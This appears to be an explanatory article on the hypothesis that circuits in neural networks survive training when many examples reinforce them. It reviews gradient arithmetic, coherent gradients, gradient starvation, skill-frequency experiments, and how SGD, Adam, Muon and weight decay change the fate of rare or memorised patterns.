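# Does the Number of Gradient Updates a Circuit Receives Decide Whether It Survives Training?

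## What is the claim that circuits survive because many examples train them?

The frequency hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why some of the mechanisms that form inside an artificial neural network during training last to the end, while others disappear. According to the hypothesis, a mechanism lasts when many training examples use it, because each of those examples strengthens it again. A mechanism that serves only one or two examples receives few such updates and wears away between them. Quintin Pope (2022) made this argument in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (a website for research on AI safety), to explain grokking, in which a small network memorises its training data and only much later starts to answer unseen questions correctly. The argument is not limited to grokking, because it does not depend on the arithmetic puzzles where researchers first saw that effect.

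### How training changes a network

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or text, through layers of simple units called neurons to produce an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Numbers called weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers.

The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. For classifiers and language models it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The loss is zero when p is 1, about 0.05 when p is 0.95, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, scales the step. The example's residual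 error is 1 − p, and the gradient shrinks along with it, so an example that the network already answers with near-full confidence produces almost no gradient.

Going through the whole training set before every step would be slow. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the computer instead draws a small random sample of B examples, a minibatch, and averages their gradients g₁ to g_B to update the weights w:

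w ← w − η (g₁ + … + g_B) / B

The training loop then draws the next minibatch. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction d at each step: w ← (1 − d)w. With d = 0.001, a weight that received no gradient from any example would lose 63% of its size in 1,000 steps.

An example contributes to the weight update only at steps when it is in the minibatch, and each such step is called an exposure. The weights that store its answer can change at any step, because weight decay and the gradients of other examples also act on them. Damage from those other examples is called interference.

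### What a circuit is

Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the term "circuit" more formally. They represent the network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph whose components jointly contribute to some behaviour. Training changes weights, so the useful unit for the frequency hypothesis is the set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation.

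Subject-verb agreement is a good example. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how Pythia-1b, an openly released language model, does this. At the end of training, the model handles agreement mostly with ten neurons that process the subject's number, one component that carries the number to the verb's position, and eight neurons that make candidate verbs more or less likely.

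Much earlier in training, the same model got agreement right using different components. By step 2,000 of 143,000 it scored 99.0% on the test sentences, with two other components carrying the signal. By step 18,000 a third had overtaken them, and only one of the original two still carried a minor share. Accuracy at the end was 94.8%, so the behaviour stayed roughly the same although the components producing it changed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a related case in a smaller Pythia model, where the mature circuit obscures a temporary one from earlier in training. Finding out which circuits last therefore requires examining checkpoints saved during training.

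### Pope's argument

A circuit's support is the number of training examples it helps the network predict correctly. A general circuit has large support. A memorising circuit, which Pope calls "shallow", stores the answer to one or a few examples.

Pope treats each training example as a push towards weights that predict it well. A general circuit helps predict more of the training data, so it receives more pushes. Suppose the training set has 10,000 examples and each minibatch has 100. A circuit that stores the answer to one example gets a direct push about once every 100 steps, while a circuit that helps predict 1,000 examples gets about ten per step.

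Memorising circuits nonetheless have an early advantage, because they are easier to form. Pope describes memorisation as a simple lookup, in which one part detects a particular input and another produces the matching answer. Only training on the stored example repairs this lookup, and training on the others can damage it. This is a small-scale version of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns a second task and loses the first. A general circuit is also damaged but recovers more often, and in Pope's account it gradually replaces the memorising circuits. Pope adds that weight decay and the randomness of minibatches should speed up this change, since both weaken memorising circuits faster than general ones.

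Pope illustrates this with two examples and an attention head. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs. Each head has a query-key circuit, which determines which parts of the input the head uses, and an output-value circuit, which determines how those parts affect its output.

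A network can memorise the answers to two inputs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with either two heads or one. With two heads, the query-key circuit of the first responds to (x₁, y₁) and triggers an output-value circuit that produces answer 1, and the second head does the same for the other pair. With one head, the query-key circuit responds to either pair and the output-value circuit produces the matching answer. Both arrangements give the same outputs on the training data. In a training set of 10,000 examples, though, each of the two separate heads has one example that reinforces it and 9,999 that may degrade it, while the shared head has two that reinforce it and 9,998 that may degrade it. Because the shared head gets twice the reinforcement with almost the same exposure to damage, Pope expects SGD to end up with that arrangement.

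This argument assumes that both examples push the same weights in the same direction, because only those weights get double the updates. If the weights that recognise (x₁, y₁) are separate from those that recognise (x₂, y₂), each group still gets its updates from a single example, and the "general" head is two memorising circuits in the same head. Chatterjee (2020) had explained two years earlier, in *Coherent Gradients*, that the total gradient is a sum over examples, so it is strongest in the directions that many examples' gradients share.

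"General" here refers only to the number of training examples a circuit serves, not to how well it works on unseen data. Pope stresses that both arrangements in the two-example case merely memorise and would probably fail on new inputs.

Pope needs a further step to explain real generalisation, and labels it as more speculative. The step is that, at some point, a circuit can fit more examples only by modelling the process that produced them. Pope's example is multiplication modulo a number p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the product by p. Plain multiplication gives the right answer whenever the product is below p. With p = 97, it works for 8 × 9 = 72 but fails for 10 × 12 = 120, where the answer is 23. A circuit that did plain multiplication would get many training pairs right, and some unseen pairs too.

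### Formation, retention and cause

Three claims are bundled together in this argument, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

A circuit forms when it first appears in training. If more examples push towards a circuit, it should form sooner than an equally complicated circuit with less support. The circuits must be equally complicated for this comparison because Pope writes both that general circuits get a greater push towards forming and that memorising circuits form more easily. Both statements can be true only if general circuits are harder to build, so that they take longer to form despite the stronger push.

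Chatterjee trained a small network on images of handwritten digits after shuffling some of the labels, which leaves the affected examples with little in common. The network learned the examples with intact labels faster. But in every version of the experiment, it eventually fit all its training examples, including the shuffled ones, so the result bears only on how fast a network learns, not on what it later loses.

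Retention is the persistence of a circuit that already exists. Here the prediction is that circuits with little support fade as training goes on and circuits with a lot of support stay, even if they began equally strong. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, worked out a minimal version. They gave each pattern in the data a single strength, which moves towards a target whenever the pattern appears and shrinks by a fraction d at every step. If the pattern appears with probability q per step, its expected strength settles at this share of the target:

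(1 − d)ηq / (d + (1 − d)ηq)

With η = 0.1 and d = 0.001, a pattern that appears in one step out of 10 settles at 91% of its target, compared with 50% for one step in 100 and 1% for one in 10,000. So the retention claim is coherent, with a soft threshold. However, the model assumes the two opposing forces and gives each pattern a separate strength, whereas circuits in a real network share weights.

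The third claim is that circuits with large support last *because* they receive more updates. But a circuit with large support tends to have other properties that could also explain why it lasts. It may be simpler than the lookups it replaces, for example, and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had already offered a rival account of grokking along those lines. Within two weeks, Pope came close to conceding the overlap. In a reply to Hebbar (2022), in *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, Pope was "not certain the hypothesis is correct" and suspected that a bias of SGD towards general circuits and a bias of random starting weights towards simple functions have identical effects inside a network. If so, observing which circuits survive can't distinguish the two biases.

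An intervention might show whether update frequency is the cause. If it is, repeating one memorised example often enough should preserve its memorising circuit, even though the circuit is no simpler than before. Cutting the updates to a general circuit should also weaken that circuit.

The number of updates does not fully predict what a network retains when something steadily erases their effect. Gao and colleagues trained a small network on arbitrary pairings of identifiers and labels. They placed extra repetitions of a chosen group either early or late in the run, keeping the total number of exposures the same. Under fairly strong weight decay, the network gave the correct labels for that group an average probability of 0.416 when the repetitions came early and 0.724 when they came late. Without weight decay, the gap was below 0.02.

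Updates also differ in size, which Pope's argument doesn't account for. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that the idea of examples reinforcing one another holds only at the very start of training, while the network still gets most examples wrong. Later, a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient. A circuit trained by a thousand well-fitted examples may therefore be receiving a thousand updates that are each close to zero.

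### The tests Pope proposed

Pope thought the hypothesis "probably true" but had not tested it, and suggested two experiments. Both use saliency, a score for how much a neuron contributed to a given output.

For the first, a researcher would record every neuron's saliency on every prediction, compute each neuron's median for each epoch (one full pass through the training data), and plot the medians as a histogram. While memorising circuits dominate, a typical neuron matters for only a few outputs, so its median is low. As general circuits form, a small group of neurons should start to matter for many outputs, and the histogram should develop a longer right tail.

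The second experiment would delete the k most salient neurons at each epoch and measure the harm. If individual circuits come to handle more of the predictions, deleting these neurons should do more harm late in training than early.

Later work has come close to running both tests, with mixed results. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to agreement and counted how many it took to control half of the behaviour. The number generally fell over training in Pythia-1b and in most of ten runs of a smaller model, which fits Pope's picture of work concentrating in fewer places. But the number fluctuated in Pythia-1b, from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues also measured only one grammatical task, so they could not show whether neurons came to serve a wider range of outputs. They offer no tested explanation for the change.

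*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) provides weak evidence against Pope's first prediction. It followed five tasks through the training of OLMo-2-1B, another open language model, and scored the reuse of components within each task's circuit. The scores were highest in the first 32 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, at 44% to 67%, and then declined. The evidence is weak because the model performed near chance on three of the tasks for most of the main training stage, so it may have had few working components to reuse.

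For the deletion test, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing neurons tuned to one class of image did more harm early in training than late, except in one group of layers. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes networks that generalise as more robust to losing neurons than networks that memorise. But Pope's prediction concerns only the most salient neurons, and a network could depend heavily on a few of those while tolerating the loss of most others.

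Clear positive results on both tests would still not settle the third claim. Pope acknowledges that the experiments could show general circuits replacing memorising ones, but not that they did so because they made more predictions. The only remedy Pope could think of was to find a set of memorising circuits and a general circuit that make the same predictions, record the gradients each receives, and hope to see the general circuit getting more frequent or stronger updates as it takes over. That result would also be hard to interpret, because a circuit that handles more examples will tend to get more frequent updates whether or not the updates are why it lasts.

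## How does the number of examples reach a circuit's weights?

Pope argues from the number of pushes a circuit receives. The update rule only adds up the gradients of the examples in a batch and moves each weight by the total, so that number doesn't appear in it. Writing out the total for a single weight shows when large support matters.

### The pull on a shared weight

In a network that sorts inputs into two classes, an example's margin, m, is the score for the right class minus the score for the wrong one. The network assigns the right class a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 5 gives 99.3%. The loss −log p then equals log(1 + e^(−m)), which is called the logistic loss.

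If the margin of example i rises slightly, its loss falls at a rate of 1 − p, which is the residual error rᵢ. A weight w changes that margin at some rate aᵢ, which is zero if the example doesn't use w. With n training examples, one step of gradient descent over the whole set changes w by

Δw = (η / n) × (r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ + … + rₙaₙ)

If k examples use the weight equally and have the same residual error r, the sum in brackets is k × r × a, so the pull on the weight depends on support times remaining error. With a = 1, a circuit serving 1,000 examples that the network already predicts at 99.9% receives a pull of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A single example that the network gets almost entirely wrong produces about the same pull.

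The general circuit can persist even when the pull on it is weak, because the pull grows again if something damages the circuit. If the probability of the correct answer on each of its 1,000 examples drops from 99.9% to 99%, the pull rises from 1 to 10. The same drop on one memorised example raises the pull from 0.001 to 0.01. So near the end of training, having many examples mostly helps a circuit by strengthening the pull that repairs it after damage.

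The rates aᵢ can also have opposite signs, so examples can cancel each other's effect on a weight. If 600 examples push a weight up and 400 push it down, all with equal strength, the net push equals that of 200 examples.

### One general weight and a hundred private ones

Suppose a training set has N = 100 examples, and the margin of each is g + s. The general weight g is common to all of them, while each example has its own private weight s, which stands for a memorising circuit. All the weights start at zero, and every step uses the full training set (full-batch gradient descent). The examples are interchangeable, so they all have the same residual error r at any moment. The general weight collects 100 terms and each private weight collects one:

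Δg = ηr and Δs = ηr / 100

The general weight grows 100 times as fast as each private weight at every step, so g is always 100 times s. When the margin reaches 5, g supplies about 4.95 of it and s about 0.05. The private weights could have fitted all the examples alone, but with η = 0.1 they would need about 152,000 steps to reach a margin of 5, compared with about 1,500 for the two kinds of weight together.

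Each step here uses all 100 examples, so all 101 weights receive the same number of updates, and g grows faster because its updates are larger. If each step instead used one random example, all updates would be the same size, but g would change at every step and each private weight only about once in 100 steps. On average, g would still change 100 times as much as each private weight. The growth of a weight depends on the summed signal, which can come from larger updates or more frequent ones. The spacing of updates can matter only if something else, such as weight decay, changes the weights in between.

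Some experimental evidence supports this. Chatterjee repeated the experiment on handwritten digits with full-batch training and got qualitatively similar generalisation. So the idea that general circuits win because their updates come more often is, taken literally, wrong or at least incomplete, though it could still be right that they win because more examples contribute to their updates.

### Gradient starvation

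As g grows, it reduces the error that would otherwise train the private weights. When the margin reaches 5, the residual error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the gradient on each private weight is 75 times smaller. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, because the features a network learns first reduce the gradient to other features that would help with the same examples.

Starvation can also protect memorising circuits. Suppose the private weights formed first, so that each s is already 5 while g is still 0. The general weight still grows 100 times as fast as the private ones, but the residual error is now so small that g would take about 228,000 steps to reach 5. By then each private weight would have grown slightly, to about 5.05, because both kinds of weight raise the margin and the gradient pushes both up.

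The argument for retention has a serious gap. The summed gradient explains why a general circuit forms faster than equally simple memorising circuits, but not why existing memorising circuits should disappear. That requires some other force to weaken them.

Real networks have several layers, which strengthens the advantage of shared weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) explains this with models in which two weights are multiplied together. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth compounds. If g and every s in the 100-example case are products of two weights that each start at 0.01, g grows 50,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 5, while each s grows by only 11%.

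Chatterjee and Zielinski also gave memorisation a head start. They trained a network with two hidden neurons, a general neuron that received the feature common to all the training examples and a memorising neuron that did not. The general neuron's outgoing weight started at 0.01 and the memorising neuron's at 0.1 or 0.2, but the general neuron still overtook the memorising one. With a large enough head start, the memorising neuron stayed ahead and the network did badly on new data. So more support can make up for forming later, but only if the other circuit's lead is not too large.

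### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee's coherent gradients hypothesis (2020) is an earlier and more general statement of the same mechanism, without reference to circuits. It assumes that similar examples have similar gradients, so training favours changes that help many examples at once. Which examples count as similar depends on the current weights and can change during training.

Chatterjee also connects the mechanism to performance on unseen data, a connection Pope only speculated about. Removing one training example makes little difference to a weight change that hundreds of examples support, but it eliminates a change that only that example supports. A network that depends little on any single training example should do about as well on new examples as on those it was trained on.

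To test this, one needs a measure of how far examples agree. Chatterjee (2020), in *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, proposed one that counts how many examples in a sample benefit, on average, from a small step along the gradient of any one of them. For a sample of n examples it is

coherence = n × |average gradient|² / average of |each gradient|²

If all the gradients are identical, the value is n. If they are all at right angles to each other, it is 1, because a step for one example helps only that example. In the 100-example case it is 50.5. Half of each example's squared gradient lies along g, so a step for one example helps that example fully and each of the other 99 half as much. Coherence measures how well the gradients agree rather than how strong they are. The residual error cancels out of the formula, so the value stays at 50.5 throughout training even as the pull on g collapses.

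Chatterjee and Zielinski measured coherence in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on samples of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Coherence started near 1, peaked at about 40 in the first few epochs, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and ended near 1 again. When they replaced the photographs with random noise, which a network can only memorise, coherence usually stayed below 5.

Photographs that the network reliably learns early had higher coherence than ones it learns late. But when a network was trained on one photograph at a time, the number of steps it needed showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This is good evidence that the early photographs are quick to learn because of what they have in common with others, rather than because each is easy by itself.

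Chatterjee's experiment with shuffled digit labels also shows support mattering more early in training and residual error mattering more later. Chatterjee used a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights to estimate how much of each reduction in loss came from examples with intact labels. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the intact examples contributed more at first. Within a few steps the network had fitted most of them, and the shuffled examples then contributed more for most of the remaining training. With 75% shuffled, there was no such crossover, probably because there were so many shuffled examples that their signals, though individually weak, dominated the total.

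*Suppressing rare gradients.* The most direct test changes the update rule so that a few examples can no longer move a weight very far. For each weight, Chatterjee clipped the highest and lowest of the 100 per-example gradients in a minibatch. With two or more clipped at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, whereas ordinary training also fitted the shuffled labels.

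Chatterjee and Zielinski later applied a version that needs less computation to ImageNet. They averaged the gradients within each of three separate groups of 256 images, then used the middle of the three averages for each weight. The table compares this with ordinary averaging. The gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new images, in percentage points.

| Training images | Ordinary averaging | Middle of three |
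|---|---|---|
| All real | Fits nearly everything; gap 47.15 | Fits nearly everything; gap 43.34 |
| Half replaced by noise | Fits real images and noise; gap 77.13 | Fits the real images only; gap 25.90 |
| All replaced by noise | Fits the noise | Learns nothing |

These interventions show that memorisation depends on gradients that few examples share. However, they test only whether a memorising circuit forms. The suppressed networks never memorised the noise, so the experiments can't show whether an existing memorising circuit would fade. The first row also suggests that support and generalisation are not the same, since a 43-point gap remained after the suppression.

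*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) finds that training with steps close to the largest that remain stable favours some groups of examples over others. Giving a group's examples random directions while keeping the size of their displacement the same removed the advantage, so large gradients were not enough unless their directions agreed.

The link between coherence and generalisation is not as simple as the hypothesis suggests. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* quotes a 2020 passage in which Chatterjee and Zielinski concluded that "this connection is complicated". In their 2022 paper, for example, coherence in AlexNet, an older image classifier, also reached 40 on pure noise, though the peak for real photographs was more than twice as high. The noise examples' gradients had little in common in the first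 layer, where coherence was about 1, but high values in later layers raised the average.

In the small network with two hidden neurons, the memorising neuron's outgoing weight has perfect coherence because every training example pushes it in the same direction, even though the weights leading into that neuron store each example separately. A single weight can thus have large support while belonging to a set of lookups. To test the frequency hypothesis, researchers therefore have to measure support over all the weights that carry out a computation, not just one weight at the end of it.

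### Setting the frequencies by hand

In natural data, common patterns may also be simpler. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates frequency from simplicity with an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 positions indicate which of 500 subtasks applies, and the remaining 100 contain the data. Each subtask has its own three data positions, and the answer is whether the number of ones there is odd or even. The subtasks are equally complicated but differ in frequency. Subtask i appears in proportion to i^(−1.4), so the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

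Networks with one hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. For each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. This is among the clearest evidence on formation because the experimenters set the frequencies. The result also fits the point about summed signal. Each batch had 20,000 examples, which works out to about 6,900 for the most common subtask and about one for the rarest, so most subtasks contributed to nearly every update, but in different amounts.

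Michaud and colleagues expected the time to learn a subtask to scale as 1/frequency, but measured frequency^(−0.81). A subtask that was 10 times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than 10 times.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out a simplified version in which proportionality is exact. Their model represents each skill's strength as a product of two numbers, much like the two-layer weights above. For a skill with frequency q, the strength after t steps, as a share of its target, is

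1 / (1 + C × e^(−2ηqSt))

where S is the size of the target and C depends on the starting strength. Frequency and time appear only as the product qt, so a skill that is half as common takes exactly twice as long.

Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network learning a single skill, then predicted when a network trained with SGD would acquire each of five skills. The predictions matched well, even though the fifth skill was about 13 times rarer than the first. A small transformer followed the same rule for when each skill first appeared. The predictions were less accurate for how long a network took to finish learning a skill, because real networks spread each skill over several neurons that learn at different speeds.

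The model's predictions were also less accurate for skills with very few examples. The networks needed roughly 800 training examples to learn a skill, and with far fewer they learned even less than the model predicted. Nam and colleagues suggest that the network may treat a handful of rare examples as noise in the more common skills. If so, a very small number of examples contributes less to learning a skill than its share of the gradient would suggest.

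Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, argue that learning time does not scale as 1/frequency with optimisers other than plain SGD. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one 10 times rarer than the other, using Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the update to each weight. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and began to improve rapidly just after the network had finished learning the common one.

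Their explanation again uses support times remaining error. In their model, a skill with frequency q and remaining error u has a signal of q × u, and how fast it is learned depends on its share of the total signal. Suppose two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1. At first, the rare skill has 10% of the total signal. When the common skill's error has fallen to 1%, the rare skill's error is still about 60%. Their signals are then about 0.009 and 0.06, so the rare skill has about 87% of the total.

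This differs from gradient starvation in the 100-example case, where the general and private weights could both fit the same examples, so once one set did, the other permanently lost its signal. The rare skill is learned later, but most of its error remains until then because the skills apply to different examples.

Natural text has no labelled subtasks, so a skill's support is harder to measure. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate it by grouping 10,000 predictions of a small Pythia model by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, and on the parity task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. They also found that most predictions in text seem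 to rely on several skills at once. For these reasons, a circuit's support in a language model can be estimated only roughly.

None of the parity results so far concern retention. In the model of Nam and colleagues, skills don't affect one another and a skill's strength can only rise towards its target, so skills can't be forgotten. They can be when a network has too little room, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, where up to 100 skills shared 10 dimensions and improving one could damage another. Some skills never developed, and some ended up worse than random guessing because stronger skills moved the weights in the opposite direction. Skills could also improve and then get worse. In that setting, frequency can affect what a network keeps as well as what it learns first, but only because the skills compete for the same weights.

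## Does the choice of optimiser change how much frequency matters?

The calculations with one general weight and a hundred private ones used plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its total gradient. Developers of large language models rarely use plain gradient descent, and for years they mostly used Adam or its variant AdamW. More recently, the developers of GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 used the Muon optimiser for pretraining, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Both Adam and Muon make the size of an update depend less on the size of the gradient, so both should shrink the advantage of circuits that many examples support.

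### How Adam rescales an update

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of its gradient G, and v, of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction in the first steps, the rule is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)G²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how far back the averages reach. With β₂ = 0.999, v covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, m equals G and √v equals the size of G, so the weight moves by η however small the gradient is. Researchers often study a simplified version called sign descent, in which every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η.

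In the 100-example case with full batches, sign descent moves the general weight g and each private weight s by the same amount at every step, which removes the 100-to-1 advantage g had under gradient descent. When the margin reaches 5, g and s each contribute 2.5, whereas under gradient descent g contributed 4.95 and s only 0.05.

Equal steps also change what happens when the memorising circuits form first. With every s already at 5 and g at 0, gradient descent with η = 0.1 needed about 228,000 steps to bring g to 5, while sign descent needs 50. But each s also grows by 5 in those 50 steps, so g never catches up. Sign descent removes the faster growth that would have let the general circuit overtake the memorising ones.

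### Rare classes under gradient descent and Adam

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-Small, an early language model, with SGD and with Adam. They sorted the tokens it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam reduced the loss in every group.

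They then built an image dataset with the same imbalance, using the ten usual classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and about 10,000 new classes with five images each. To make the new classes, they copied digits and added a barcode in the corner. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which were half of the data, whereas Adam made progress on both halves. Gradient descent failed because each rare class's share of the summed gradient was too small, even though every step used every image and so no class missed an update.

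Two further results suggest that the imbalance caused the gap. SGD and Adam did about equally well on a balanced subset of ImageNet but not on an imbalanced one, and giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD.

Kunstner and colleagues also solved a simple case in which each class has its own input. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class that makes up a share π of the data falls in proportion to 1/(πt) after time t, so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on π. This case favours sign descent because no two classes share an input weight. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that sign descent scales better than gradient descent when the k-th most common word has a frequency of about 1/k, but worse when frequencies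 fall faster than that.

### Small batches bring frequency back

In the calculation with equal steps, every weight received a gradient at every step. If each batch is instead one random example, the general weight still gets a gradient of size r at every step, but each private weight gets one only once in 100 steps on average. Pure sign descent moves a private weight only when it gets a gradient, so the 100-to-1 ratio returns.

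Adam falls in between. If its running averages span many of these gaps, v for a private weight averages r²/100, so √v is about r/10, while m averages r/100. The private weight's average step is therefore about η/10, which gives the general weight a 10 to 1 advantage. At that ratio, g would supply about 4.5 of a margin of 5.

The literal version of the frequency hypothesis partly holds under Adam. Under gradient descent, 100 updates of size r/100 have the same effect as one update of size r, but under Adam they move the weight about ten times as far. The spacing of updates therefore matters under Adam even when nothing erodes the weight in between.

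Adam can also strengthen interference. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed the scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. A rare token's score gets a large upward push when the token appears and a small downward push at nearly every other step. Under SGD, the downward push shrinks along with the token's predicted probability, and the pushes balance when that probability matches the token's frequency. Adam divides the upward push by a running average that the push itself has just enlarged. The average then shrinks, so Adam divides the later downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.

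As a result, the token settles below its true frequency. How far below depends on κ, the gap between appearances divided by the length of Adam's memory:

predicted probability / true frequency = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

This ratio is 0.98 for κ = 0.1, 0.77 for κ = 1 and 0.03 for κ = 10. A lower learning rate doesn't change the ratio, because it shrinks both pushes equally. The formula assumes evenly spaced appearances and leaves out the running average m. With random spacing, the shortfall was larger whenever κ was well above 1.

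Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with batches of 256. With β₂ = 0.95, the model assigned a typical rare token about 7% of the probability that its frequency warranted, compared with about 94% with β₂ = 0.999. In pretraining, where a batch can contain millions of tokens, this problem should affect only extremely rare tokens, but in fine-tuning on small batches it could affect a substantial part of the vocabulary.

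### How Muon equalises directions

Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. The gradient of a matrix can be written as a sum of independent directions:

G = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each b is a pattern of inputs, each a is a pattern of outputs, and σ is the strength of the link between them. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, then sets every non-zero σ to approximately 1. If one fact appears 100 times as often as another and they use unrelated patterns, the ratio of their strengths in the gradient is initially about 100 to 1, but Muon updates both about equally.

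Muon does not equalise circuits that share a direction. In the 100-example case, all the weights feed a single margin, so the gradient matrix has one row and therefore only one direction. Muon would rescale the whole row, leaving the 100-to-1 ratio unchanged.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SGD, Adam and Muon to train a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often and most of whom appeared rarely. All three optimisers reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did clearly better than Adam. Most of Muon's gain remained when they used it only for the feed-forward layers and the output-value circuits of the attention heads, which are thought to store facts.

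Their theory also explains why Adam is less reliable here. Adam evens out the size of updates across individual weights, so facts are learned at similar rates if each has its own weights. When facts share weights, some can still be learned much more slowly than others.

Muon may help mainly by learning rare classes sooner. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) solved a linear model in which gradient descent learns common classes faster than rare ones, while a simplified Muon learns all classes at the same rate, though both reach the same solution. In their image classifiers, where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones, Muon's lead on rare classes was also largest early in training.

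### When equal updates favour memorisation

If support helps general circuits win, a network should memorise more when its optimiser reduces the influence of support. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested this in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, using a network with seven input channels, seven output channels and a shared hidden layer. Every pair of input and output channels had the same task of turning the numbers 1 to 4 into fixed outputs, but each input channel encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs.

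With SGD, the network learned one shared solution that also worked for the 35 unseen pairs. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 training pairs equally well but failed on the unseen ones. The shared solution receives the largest summed signal because it serves all 14 training pairs, so this result is good evidence that gradient descent's preference for it depends on the update rule. Losing that preference isn't always harmful. When an image dataset contained a bright pixel that revealed the label, networks trained with SGD relied on the pixel more heavily than those trained with Muon.

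A similar difference appears in language models. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) mixed ordinary text with passages of shuffled tokens, which a model could learn only by rote. The table gives the share of next tokens that each model reproduced from its training text.

| Optimiser | Ordinary text | Shuffled text | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 2.310 |
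| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 1.440 |
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 1.143 |

SGD's low score on shuffled text partly reflects slower training, since its loss was still twice Muon's. But slower training doesn't explain why SGD did best on ordinary text. With all three optimisers, the model learned ordinary text long before shuffled text, so shared patterns still came first.

### Weight decay and rare words

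Adam's rescaling doesn't protect rare tokens from weight decay. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Rare tokens took longer to learn than common ones, and stronger decay widened the gap.

Raising the decay setting from 0 to 1 increased the average loss only from 0.051 to 0.068. The loss rose more, from 0.066 to 0.163, when every distinct token was weighted equally, so that rare tokens counted as much as common ones. Accuracy weighted the same way barely changed, from 98.80% to 98.71%, so the models became less confident about rare tokens but still mostly predicted them correctly.

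This fits the idea that circuits with little support are more vulnerable to decay. But the main comparison is between finished models, so it can't show whether training built up confidence in rare tokens and then eroded it, or never built it up.

### The same algorithm in 154 or 254 neurons

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, came closer to measuring retention. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 31 and found the same algorithm, based on periodic functions, under every learning rule that led to grokking, but the number of neurons that carried it out differed between rules.

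With Adam, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256, a count based on how evenly the outgoing weights are spread. Scaling the gradients to the same size for every neuron raised the count to 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

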